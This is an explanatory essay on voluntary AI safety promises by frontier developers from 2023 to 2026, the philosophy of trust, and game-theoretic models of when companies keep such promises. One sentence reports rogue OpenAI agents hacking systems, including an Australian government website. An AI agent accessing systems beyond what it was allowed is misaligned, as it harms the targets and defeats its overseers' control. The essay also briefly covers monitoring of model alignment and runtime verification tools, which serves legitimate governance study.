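# Trust and broken promises in the self-regulation of AI companies

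## What have AI companies promised, and to whom?

Self-regulation means that an industry or a company sets, applies and enforces its own rules, with no legal duty to do so. Governments have relied heavily on it since 2023 to manage advanced artificial intelligence. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have promised to test their most capable models for dangers, involve outsiders in the testing and report what they find. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which a company makes publicly to a government or to people at large but which no court can enforce as such. Several American states and the European Union have since written some of these duties into law.

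The promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies disclose what they know about these models mainly in two kinds of document. A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a developer's report on how it tested a particular model and what risks it found. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, for instance by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three contained conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved too weak, and rules on when to test, typically during training, before deployment and again afterwards. Deployment means making a model available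 for use outside the team that built it, though people disagree about where it begins. An outsider needs the framework to learn what the company said it would do about a dangerous model, and the model card to learn how close a given model came to being dangerous.

Companies, governments and the public depend on one another. A developer holds the model and the test results, but it cannot give a believable assurance of safety alone, because it profits from a favourable answer. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that the world should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". Governments also know things about their adversaries that developers do not. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that US officials had briefed leading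 AI companies on cyber threats by mid-2023.

Governments can legislate and hire testers with knowledge of weapons and cyberattack, but they cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. Members of the public use the models and live with the consequences when something goes wrong. They can switch products or vote differently, but they can base those decisions only on what companies and governments publish. In 2024, Gillian Hadfield, who studies technology and society at the University of Toronto, observed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that neither the public nor government leaders could see enough to assess the risks of frontier models.

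### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that another eight companies had joined on 12 September. The text for that second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains the same promise to publish.

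That promise is the sixth commitment, which the fact sheet for the July event lists under the heading "Earning the Public's Trust". The fact sheet survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full wording, in which the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, weaknesses that affect how people should use the model, and effects on society such as bias. It should also give the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether they can make it misbehave.

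The companies promised to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". There is a sound reason for this exception, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be useful to an attacker, but the company itself judges what is responsible. The promise applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", whose examples include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every major model since then, but if it means the day of release, it excludes a model that only equals its best rival. The promise also sets no deadline, leaving open whether a company must publish its report when it releases the model or may do so weeks later.

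The companies made a looser promise to governments. They would "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum they would set up or join. They also promised to draw on independent experts for red-teaming, but the commitments do not give those experts a right to publish their findings or take them to a regulator.

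The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. OpenAI also posted the commitments on its own website, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so it would be hard to argue that the promise was only to the Biden administration.

### Bletchley and access to unreleased models

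Outsiders see a published report after the company has done its testing, and the British government wanted its own people to test models earlier. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, it also encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, reasoning in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that transparency can increase public trust. Seven companies published theirs on 27 October.

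On the summit's second day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from the main developers. The meeting produced a short statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which the participants recognised the importance of testing the next generation of models together. In a passage on the responsibilities of governments, they agreed that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The statement contains no promise by a named company to hand over a named model.

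The closest thing to a promise of access is in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the host's own account of the meeting. According to this summary, the companies agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". The UK also "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to work with its new AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025) so that it could test frontier models before deployment. The summary does not list the companies that made these commitments or specify how long before release the Institute would get a model, what kind of access its testers would have, or what would happen if they found something alarming. By the following spring, there was a dispute over whether companies had given the access they had agreed to,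 as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted.

No one at Bletchley promised to publish anything. The governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, but only when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A country with no frontier developer and no testing institute of its own would therefore depend on what its allies chose to share. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed the plan. He said voluntary commitments were good but "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

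### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the most detailed of the texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All seven companies from the July 2023 event took part, as did newcomers such as Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives 21 May 2024 as the date of publication and 7 February 2025 as the date of an update that added further organisations, though some press reports date the commitments to February 2024.

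In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In the framework, it would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also reaffirmed the main practices from the 2023 White House list, including public reporting of what their models can and cannot do. This extended the reporting promise to firms that had not made it at the White House.

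Two of the eight numbered paragraphs deal with disclosure. Under paragraph VII, companies will "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning their risk assessments, thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. They may hold back details whose release would raise risks or expose trade secrets out of proportion to the good it would do the public. It is unclear whether this proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. If it applies to both, a company has to weigh even a small increase in risk against the benefit of disclosure, whereas under the narrower reading any increase in risk would justify withholding information.

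The signatories agreed that a company "should still share" details it cannot make public with trusted actors, including its home government. They defined that as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic have theirs in the United States, so British or Australian officials can claim the same information only as another kind of trusted actor, "as appropriate". In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025) tried to separate what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only trusted actors.

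Under Paragraph VIII, companies will "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the safety framework and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no external actors, but on a plain reading it must still say so. Paragraph I also leaves companies discretion over testing, since they should consider results from independent evaluators and home governments "as appropriate".

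The text also allowed a company to change its approach, because the science was young, so long as it announced the change publicly and gave its reasons. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment but did not define "deployment", though they did define "frontier AI" and "home governments". They appointed no one to check whether companies kept their promises. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

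### The White House Accord of September 2026

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine frontier models before their public release. The order was apparently a response to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In early August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for such models. The administration kept the rulebook private, Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

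Trump publicly released the next promise on 29 September, after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. It was a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. The Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

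The Accord consists mainly of four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The first layer is a set of internal controls with which a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". As background to that clause, Eastland (2026) recalled in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that rogue OpenAI agents had recently carried out a series of hacks, including one against an Australian government website. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third,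 an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other layers, receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing, so each company picks its own. The wording of the commitment is also inconsistent. The Accord says that companies "should" put the four layers in place, but near the end the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. They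 also acknowledge that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Accord promises less on disclosure than the texts of 2023 and 2024. The signatories want to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", but they accept no duty to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and outsiders will see them only if the company releases them. But unlike the earlier texts, the Accord gives an outside party a standing role in checking a company's controls. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety".

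None of the four sets of promises covers incident notices, in which a developer tells an affected party, a regulator or the public that its AI system did something harmful or unauthorised. The 2023 companies agreed to work towards sharing information about risks, and the 2026 signatories agreed to identify and fix problems promptly. Neither group promised to tell the victim of an incident, and neither set a deadline for doing so.

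The Accord originally had no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force agreed some with the six companies on 3 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. The announcement is the closest the Accord comes to public reporting, but it covers plans, not test results. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording is weaker for the board committee's review of compliance, as the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors, once hired, have no deadline for finishing their work.

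The table sets the promises side by side.

| Promise | Made to | Disclosure promised | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 (more companies in September) | US government and the public | A report on each significant new model within scope, leaving out what would be irresponsible to disclose | None | No one named |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK government, with other governments as partners | Access for government testers to unreleased models; nothing for the public | Before deployment, with no set period | The UK institute tests the models; no one named to check that companies give access |
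| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments and the public | A safety framework; public transparency on how the company applies it, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets; an explanation of any role for outsiders; further detail for trusted actors | Framework by the February 2025 summit in France; none for the rest | No one named |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | US President and the public | None to the public; auditors report to a board committee | None in the original text | Internal team, an external auditor of the company's choice, and a board committee |
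| Accord milestones, December 2026 | US administration's AI task force | An announcement of plans for technical controls | 31 December 2026 for the announcement, internal team and auditor; 31 January 2027 for minimum standards and, as an aim, the board committee's review | Each company's board committee |

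## Does voluntary self-regulation rest on trust or on incentives?

Voluntary self-regulation rests on both trust and incentives, and the balance differs from one promise to the next. A company has selfish reasons to keep a promise if outsiders would notice a breach and could punish the company for years afterwards. Those reasons are weaker if outsiders probably wouldn't notice, or if the company cares little about what happens after its next release. Governments and the public then depend on the company's honesty.

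Philosophers who write about trust distinguish it from reliance. Reliance is acting on the expectation that someone will do something, whatever their reason. Trust is reliance on someone to honour a commitment, so failure counts as betrayal and not only as disappointment. A person or company is trustworthy if it is competent and willing to do what others trust it to do, and it can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it.

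### The case for trust

The argument that self-regulation rests on trust has three premises: no court can enforce the companies' promises, outsiders cannot see whether companies keep them, and governments still hold back from legislating because the companies have made them. If all three are true, governments have set aside a protection they control and seem to have only the companies' word to rely on instead.

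Nobody can take an AI company to court simply for breaking a voluntary promise, but the company can still face other penalties. A legislature can respond with a statute, customers can leave, and employees can resign or talk to journalists. Where American states or the European Union have written some of the same duties into law, a company that breaks its promise may also be breaking the law.

Outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. On the day of a release, anyone can see whether the company has published a model card, but they can't tell from the card alone whether the company ran the tests it describes, left out an embarrassing result, or tested the version it released. The internal controls in the White House Accord of 2026 are even harder for outsiders to check, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

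Technical tools could narrow this gap, though they need the company's help. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models while people are using them. Fifteen build on technology that a major provider already uses commercially, but this does not show that they give the assurance a regulator would need. Ansari also found that the tools are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates. They therefore help most with companies that have little to hide, because a company that wanted to cheat could lie about which model it was running or tamper with the evidence meant to prove it.

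The premise about legislation is the weakest of the three because it makes a causal claim, and governments may hold back for reasons unrelated to the promises, such as fear of driving investment abroad or doubt that they know enough to write good rules. If a legislature would not have acted anyway, it gave up nothing in exchange for the companies' promises. Some governments also did act. Three months after the White House commitments of July 2023, President Biden issued an executive order, later revoked by President Trump, with reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. It is still plausible that the promises delay legislation, since a minister under pressure to act can point to them, but it is hard to say by how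 much.

Even if all three premises were true, they would establish only reliance. A government might leave an industry alone because it expects self-interest to keep the companies honest, just as a town expects its bakery to open in the morning. Whether this is trust depends on what trust adds to reliance, and the main accounts of trust differ on that.

### What it would mean to trust a company

Most later writers start from a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will towards you. You can also rely on people without depending on their good will, by counting on their habits, fears or greed. She imagined shoppers who keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have nowhere else to go. They may count on the shopkeeper's concern for profit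 to make him guard against poisoners. They may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't reduce his profit.

Baier thought that the difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

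If an official expects Google to publish its test results because a scandal would hurt sales, then on Baier's account the official is relying on Google but not trusting it. To trust Google, the official would also have to expect it to have some good will towards the public. Her qualification about profit is awkward here, because a safety promise matters most when keeping it costs money.

Baier also described trust as entrusting something to another person, who then has some discretion over how to look after it. The White House commitments gave companies this kind of discretion by letting them withhold test results that would be irresponsible to disclose. Baier illustrates the limits of discretion with a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. However kind his intentions, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody had put the decor in his care. A company that withholds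 a result to spare the public needless alarm might be overstepping in the same way, since the exception was for cases where disclosure itself would be dangerous.

Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, left good will out of the definition of trust. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), she proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but if the person brings the right amount one day, the colleague has no grounds to complain.

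This account suits voluntary commitments because a public promise commits a company whatever its motives. People who wanted to read OpenAI's safety tests could hope the company would publish them, but they could trust or distrust it on this only after it promised to do so in July 2023. The account also explains why a company that has promised nothing can escape a charge of betrayal even if it behaves worse than one that promised and fell short.

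In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley (2017) doubted that we need the idea of trust for organisations. She thought we would lose little by treating an organisation's statements like readings from a complex machine. We can ask whether the organisation's internal procedures tend to produce true statements without asking whether the organisation vouches for them. If a report turns out to be misleading, we can resent the people who helped produce it, even if we don't know who they are, just as we can resent whoever wrote graffiti on our front door. Hawley notes that Baier did not think her own account of trust between people extended easily to organisations.

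Someone applying this approach to a model card would ask who ran the tests, who could edit the results and who signed them off, not whether the company was sincere. The approach also suggests that much of what people call trust in an AI company is trust in particular executives and researchers, who may leave. Hawley offered her conclusion tentatively, and one step in her argument fits AI companies poorly. She argued that we can do without the language of trustworthiness because we can simply require institutions to be reliable, but she was confident of this only for public ones. AI companies are private, and governments accept voluntary commitments from them in place of requirements.

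The political scientist Russell Hardin made self-interest part of trust in an account he called encapsulated interest, which the research project InterPARES Trust quotes. I trust you because you value our continuing relationship and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. An AI company has such reasons if it wants to keep working with a government and keep regulating itself. If Hardin is right, trusting a company means making a judgement about its incentives, so it is a mistake to ask whether self-regulation rests on trust or on incentives.

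The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer who treats his female employees reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them nearby to fantasise about. He values the relationship and looks after most of their interests, so on Hardin's account he is trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew why he employed them. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described reliability rather than trustworthiness. A similar worry arises with a developer that takes great care over what officials can observe and neglects what they cannot, since the relationship would survive as long as nobody found out. The philosopher Laurence Becker went further and argued that trust of Hardin's kind is just knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book that Hardin edited, replies that Becker oversimplifies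 considerably.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a collection of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) was more concerned with how to place trust well than with how to define it. She argued that we need trust because no guarantee is complete. Auditors examine accounts and the police investigate crimes, but somebody has to trust the auditors and the police. It follows that people should want evidence of which AI companies are trustworthy, and about what, so that they can trust those and refuse the others. A campaign to increase trust in AI companies would therefore have the wrong aim.

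O'Neill also thought that people's conduct is better evidence of their trust than opinion polls are, but only if they have a choice. Someone who says they distrust the water company but still drinks from the tap, when they could buy bottled water, is showing some trust in it. Nobody can opt out of a public harm, so conduct in that case is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. A person can stop using a chatbot, for example, but cannot escape the consequences if it helps a stranger build a weapon. The popularity of AI products is therefore poor evidence of whether the public trusts their makers with the gravest risks.

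In her lectures, O'Neill warns about trying to replace trust with targets. Schools judged on their exam results have a reason to choose an exam board that sets easier papers, even if its syllabus is worse. She called such incentives perverse but real. Similarly, if a company's critics check only whether a model card appeared on time, the company has a reason to publish one on time with little detail.

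In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. In their model, a party seems trustworthy to the extent that it has ability (competence in the relevant domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts it) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable).

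An AI company can have some of the three qualities and lack others. A developer with honest managers may lack the biologists it needs to test whether its model can help users with pathogens, which is a failure of ability. If it has excellent biologists but doesn't report their most worrying finding, that is a failure of integrity. Government experts could help the honest company, but they would need independent access to the model to catch the dishonest one. Applying these categories to companies has limits, because Mayer and colleagues built their model of trust for one individual's trust in another and warned that researchers cause confusion when they move from individuals to larger groups.

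Mayer and colleagues also wrote that people can cooperate without trust if external controls punish deceit, if the matter is unimportant to the person relying on the other, or if the other party's motives clearly lead it to do what that person wants. Governments care about the dangers of frontier models, so cooperation without trust would have to come from controls or aligned motives. The researchers also distinguished trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but this makes employees less willing to risk telling him anything.

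A government can also act as if it trusts a company when it does not. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, the philosopher Rowland Stout describes a climber with nothing to hold on to except the hand of a partner whose grip he doubts. Stout argues that when the climber grabs the hand, he is trusting his partner to hold on, even though his attitude is one of distrust. Similarly, a government without the votes to pass a law, or the staff to enforce one, may accept a voluntary commitment because it depends on the companies, whether or not it thinks well of them.

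### The threat of law, reputation and shared exposure

Writers on regulation argue instead that companies keep unenforceable promises because they would lose more by breaking them. The most influential version of this argument is the enforcement pyramid in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the base, a regulator tries to persuade a firm to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and at the peak it takes away the firm's licence. Most regulation is done through persuasion, because firms know that the regulator can escalate. When a firm reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures.

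Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base. Above it is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules but the state approves them and punishes violations. Ordinary regulation by command is at the top. In this model, self-regulation works because the state can turn to law if it fails.

For much of the AI industry, the middle of the enforcement pyramid is missing. An official who is unhappy about a late model card can complain, and a legislature can pass a statute, but many countries have little in between. A statute takes months or years to pass, and it binds the companies that kept their promises as well as the one that did not. A company deciding whether to break a promise may reasonably doubt that a government would pass a statute over one missing document.

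Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert examined the same mechanism from the industry's side in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), a study of self-regulation by European industry. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the possibility that the state will impose rules if firms do not make their own. Firms have reason to regulate themselves under this threat when they expect legislation to cost them more than self-regulation would. The threat has to be credible, and it also has to be conditional, because firms that expect a law whatever they do gain nothing by behaving well to avoid it.

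A damaged reputation can hurt a company sooner than legislation can. A bank choosing a customer service model may avoid a developer with a record of concealing faults, and researchers who care about safety may prefer to work elsewhere. But the damage depends on people noticing a breach, understanding it and caring about it more than they care about the product. A customer who needs the most capable model may still buy it from a company that published its safety report a month late.

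Firms are also exposed to one another's failures, because an accident at one company can turn the public against the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of American nuclear operators after the accident at Three Mile Island, is named for this idea. Shared exposure gives careful companies a reason to put pressure on careless ones, but it also tempts each company to free-ride. If voters cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a careful developer pays the full cost of its tests and shares the benefit with its rivals. A careless developer saves all of that money and bears only part of the damage to the industry's standing.

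### When does it pay to keep a promise?

A simple repeated game shows how far such pressures can go. Suppose a company releases one model after another and has promised to publish a full safety report with each. Breaking the promise once saves it an amount c, which might include the cost of the tests and of any delay to the release. Outsiders detect the breach with probability p. If they do, the government ends the company's self-regulation, and the company loses V, the net value of self-regulation per release, at every later release. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives the next release relative to the present one.

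A company that loses V at every later release loses dV at the next one, d²V at the one after, and so on. These amounts add up to dV/(1 − d). The loss happens only if someone detects the breach, so its expected size is p·d·V/(1 − d). The company does at least as well by keeping its promise if

c ≤ p·d·V/(1 − d).

The same condition applies to a company that plans to break the promise at every release until it gets caught.

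Let c be 10 and V be 4. The table's third column gives the right-hand side of the condition, which is the largest saving that the threat of punishment can outweigh. The last column gives the gap between that figure and 10.

| Chance of detection (p) | Weight on the next release (d) | Largest saving the threat outweighs | Selfish choice when c = 10 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14.4 | Keep | None |
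| 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | Break | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Break | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.6 | Break | 6.4 |

With d at 0.8, the company keeps its promise only if the chance of detection is at least 0.625. With d at 0.5, no amount of scrutiny is enough, because the company would lose only 4 even if detection were certain. A company might value the future this little if it were short of money, or if it believed that the first to build the next generation of models would win the market permanently.

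The threat of law enters the calculation through V and d. The example assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If the government punishes only half the broken promises it detects, the expected loss in the table's first row drops from 14.4 to 7.2, and the company breaks its promise. Forgiveness has a similar effect. If the government restores self-regulation after three releases, the expected loss at p = 0.9 and d = 0.8 is about 7.0, which is also too small to make the company keep its promise.

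The discount factor, d, also reflects how long the company expects self-regulation to last. Suppose the company would give the next release a weight of 0.95 if self-regulation were certain to continue. If it sees an 84 per cent chance that self-regulation will continue from one release to the next, d is about 0.8. If it comes to expect a general AI law soon, regardless of its own conduct, and the chance falls to 53 per cent, d is about 0.5 and the promise is no longer worth keeping. Officials who announce that binding rules are inevitable may therefore weaken the voluntary ones in the meantime. The company also depends on the government, because it has to believe that the government will leave it alone if it behaves.

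The shortfall column shows how far keeping the promise depends on trust rather than incentives. Suppose the company's leaders care about the public or about keeping their word, so that breaking the promise would itself be a loss of g to them. The company then keeps its promise if c is no more than p·d·V/(1 − d) + g. When detection is likely and the horizon is long, g can be zero, and a government can rely on a company it does not trust at all. When the chance of detection is one in ten, g has to be at least 8.4, so most of the motive must come from conscience. Outsiders cannot observe g, so they have to judge it from the company's record and its leaders' character. Most of the philosophers above would recognise this judgement as trust.

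So the answer differs between promises that companies often make together. Everyone can see when a model card is missing, which puts p close to 1, and incentives may be enough if the government will follow through. But outsiders may never learn that a company left an alarming result out of a card it published, or that its model harmed someone who has not noticed. In both cases p depends largely on the company's candour or on an employee willing to speak up.

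The saving is also unlikely to stay fixed at 10. If a model does well in its tests, the company loses almost nothing by publishing the results and may gain sales. If the model does badly, publishing may force the company to delay the release while rivals catch up, so c rises when outsiders most need the information. A record of prompt reports on safe models is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous one. Following O'Neill's advice to place trust with care would mean looking for times when the company published something that hurt it.

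The example greatly simplifies reality. It treats a company as one person who knows the chance of being caught, and it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a breach. The second assumption is doubtful because the commitments are vaguely worded, and a company faces a smaller expected loss if it can dispute whether it broke a promise.

### Models with users, media and regulators

The repeated game takes the government's response as given. Zainab Alalawi, The Anh Han and colleagues have built models in which the other parties also respond to incentives. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy those who earn higher payoffs rather than calculate their best move, and work out which strategies spread through each population.

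Alalawi, Han and their colleagues model users, developers and regulators as three populations in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024). Users either adopt an AI system, which counts as trusting it, or stay away and get nothing. Developers can build trustworthy systems or cut corners, and regulators can regulate effectively or not bother. The main result is that trustworthy AI and user trust both require regulators to have an incentive to regulate effectively.

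In the model, the incentive can come from governments or from users. If governments reward regulators that do well, some trustworthy development and some user trust evolve, provided the system is not too risky for users. If users base their trust on how effective the regulators are, regulation becomes effective and leads to trustworthy systems, provided that regulation does not cost too much to carry out.

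Under voluntary self-regulation, a company polices itself and has no separate regulator in this sense. The rewards for doing it well have to come from users or governments who can tell good policing from bad. Users in the second version of the model can do this because they know the regulators' reputation. The public has much less information for comparing the internal safety teams of two AI companies.

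*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has large language models play users, developers and regulators, and its payoffs show when adoption puts pressure on a developer. A user who adopts a system gets a benefit b if the developer has followed the rules and the regulator has done its job. If the developer has ignored the rules, the user gets ε·b, where the risk factor ε is at most 1 and is negative when the unsafe system does net harm.

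If q is the chance that the system is safe, users do better to adopt it than to stay away when q + (1 − q)·ε is above zero. When an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good (ε = −1), they should adopt only if they think the system is more likely than not to be safe. When it does nine times as much harm (ε = −9), they should adopt only if q is above 0.9. But if ε is positive, even an unsafe system is better for the user than none, and users will adopt it however little they trust the developer. This may be true of many uses of chatbots, because the gravest risks fall mainly on other people. In such cases, self-interested users give developers no reason to be safe.

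The media can supply information that users lack. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), Fonseca, Han and colleagues modelled developers who lose their reputation when journalists report unsafe conduct. In the model, media coverage could bring about safe development and wide adoption without a formal regulator, but not if the reporting was too unreliable, or if following it or building safely cost too much. Good journalism raises p in the repeated game, and does so more easily for a late report than for a test result that never left the company.

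All of these models treat trust as something people do, which is closer to what Baier called reliance. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses a definition closer to everyday speech, in which a user trusts a developer more by monitoring it less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that, beyond some point, the more you monitor and constrain someone, the less you trust them. *Trust or Check?* also has users and developers meet repeatedly, whereas most earlier models in this literature had them meet once.

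If trust means checking less, a company can exploit it. *Trust or Check?* warns that the incentives on users and developers can allow companies to shift more and more risk onto their users. The repeated game illustrates how this might happen with safety promises. A company that faces a 0.9 chance of detection keeps its promises, and after several years of good reports, officials and journalists move on to other things. Once the chance of detection falls below 0.625, the company does better by breaking its promises, even though its values and costs haven't changed.

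## What counts as a breach of trust?

Whether a company benefits from breaking a promise depends partly on whether outsiders can agree that it broke one. They often can't, because the company denies that it promised anything or says it promised something else.

A company breaches a promise when it fails, without an adequate excuse, to do what it promised by the time it was due. It breaches trust when it betrays what others justifiably relied on, whether or not it also breaks an explicit promise.

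A company can break a promise without betraying anyone's trust, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company promises a safety report for Friday but publishes it, complete, on Monday because someone misread the calendar. It has broken its promise, but unless somebody needed the report over the weekend, nobody has much reason to feel betrayed. Now suppose the company publishes the report on Friday and every sentence is true, but its staff tested an earlier version of the model and worded the report so that readers wouldn't notice. If the company never promised to test the final version, it has kept its promise but still betrayed its readers' trust.

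### Scanlon on promises

Scanlon's *Promising* (1998) describes philosophers' two main explanations of why it is wrong to break a promise. The first is that promising is a social practice whose rules people should follow, either because the practice is useful or because it is unfair not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) notes that the practice is useful partly because promises produce trust, which makes cooperation easier. The second explanation is that someone who breaks a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations they disappoint.

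The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential version of the second explanation in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose A promises B to do X. On Scanlon's account, A has deliberately led B to expect X, knows that B wants to be assured of it, and has acted to give that assurance. A also has good reason to think the assurance has worked, and both know all this. A must then do X, unless B consents to A not doing it or A has a special justification.

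The assurance a promise gives matters even to someone who would have acted the same way without it. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, retells Scanlon's story of a man who asks you to promise not to reveal an embarrassing secret about him. He would have acted the same way if you had refused, but you still wrong him if you promise and then tell. By the same reasoning, a company can wrong the public by breaking a promise even if nobody can point to a decision they based on it.

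Scanlon also thought that people have duties about expectations they create without promising. If I carelessly lead you to expect something, and you will lose by relying on it, I have to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a warning may be enough. A warning is not enough after a promise, because I owe you what I promised and only you can release me. A government can release a company from a promise the company made to it, but the public has no practical way to do this, so a company that wants to change a public promise can only give notice and explain why.

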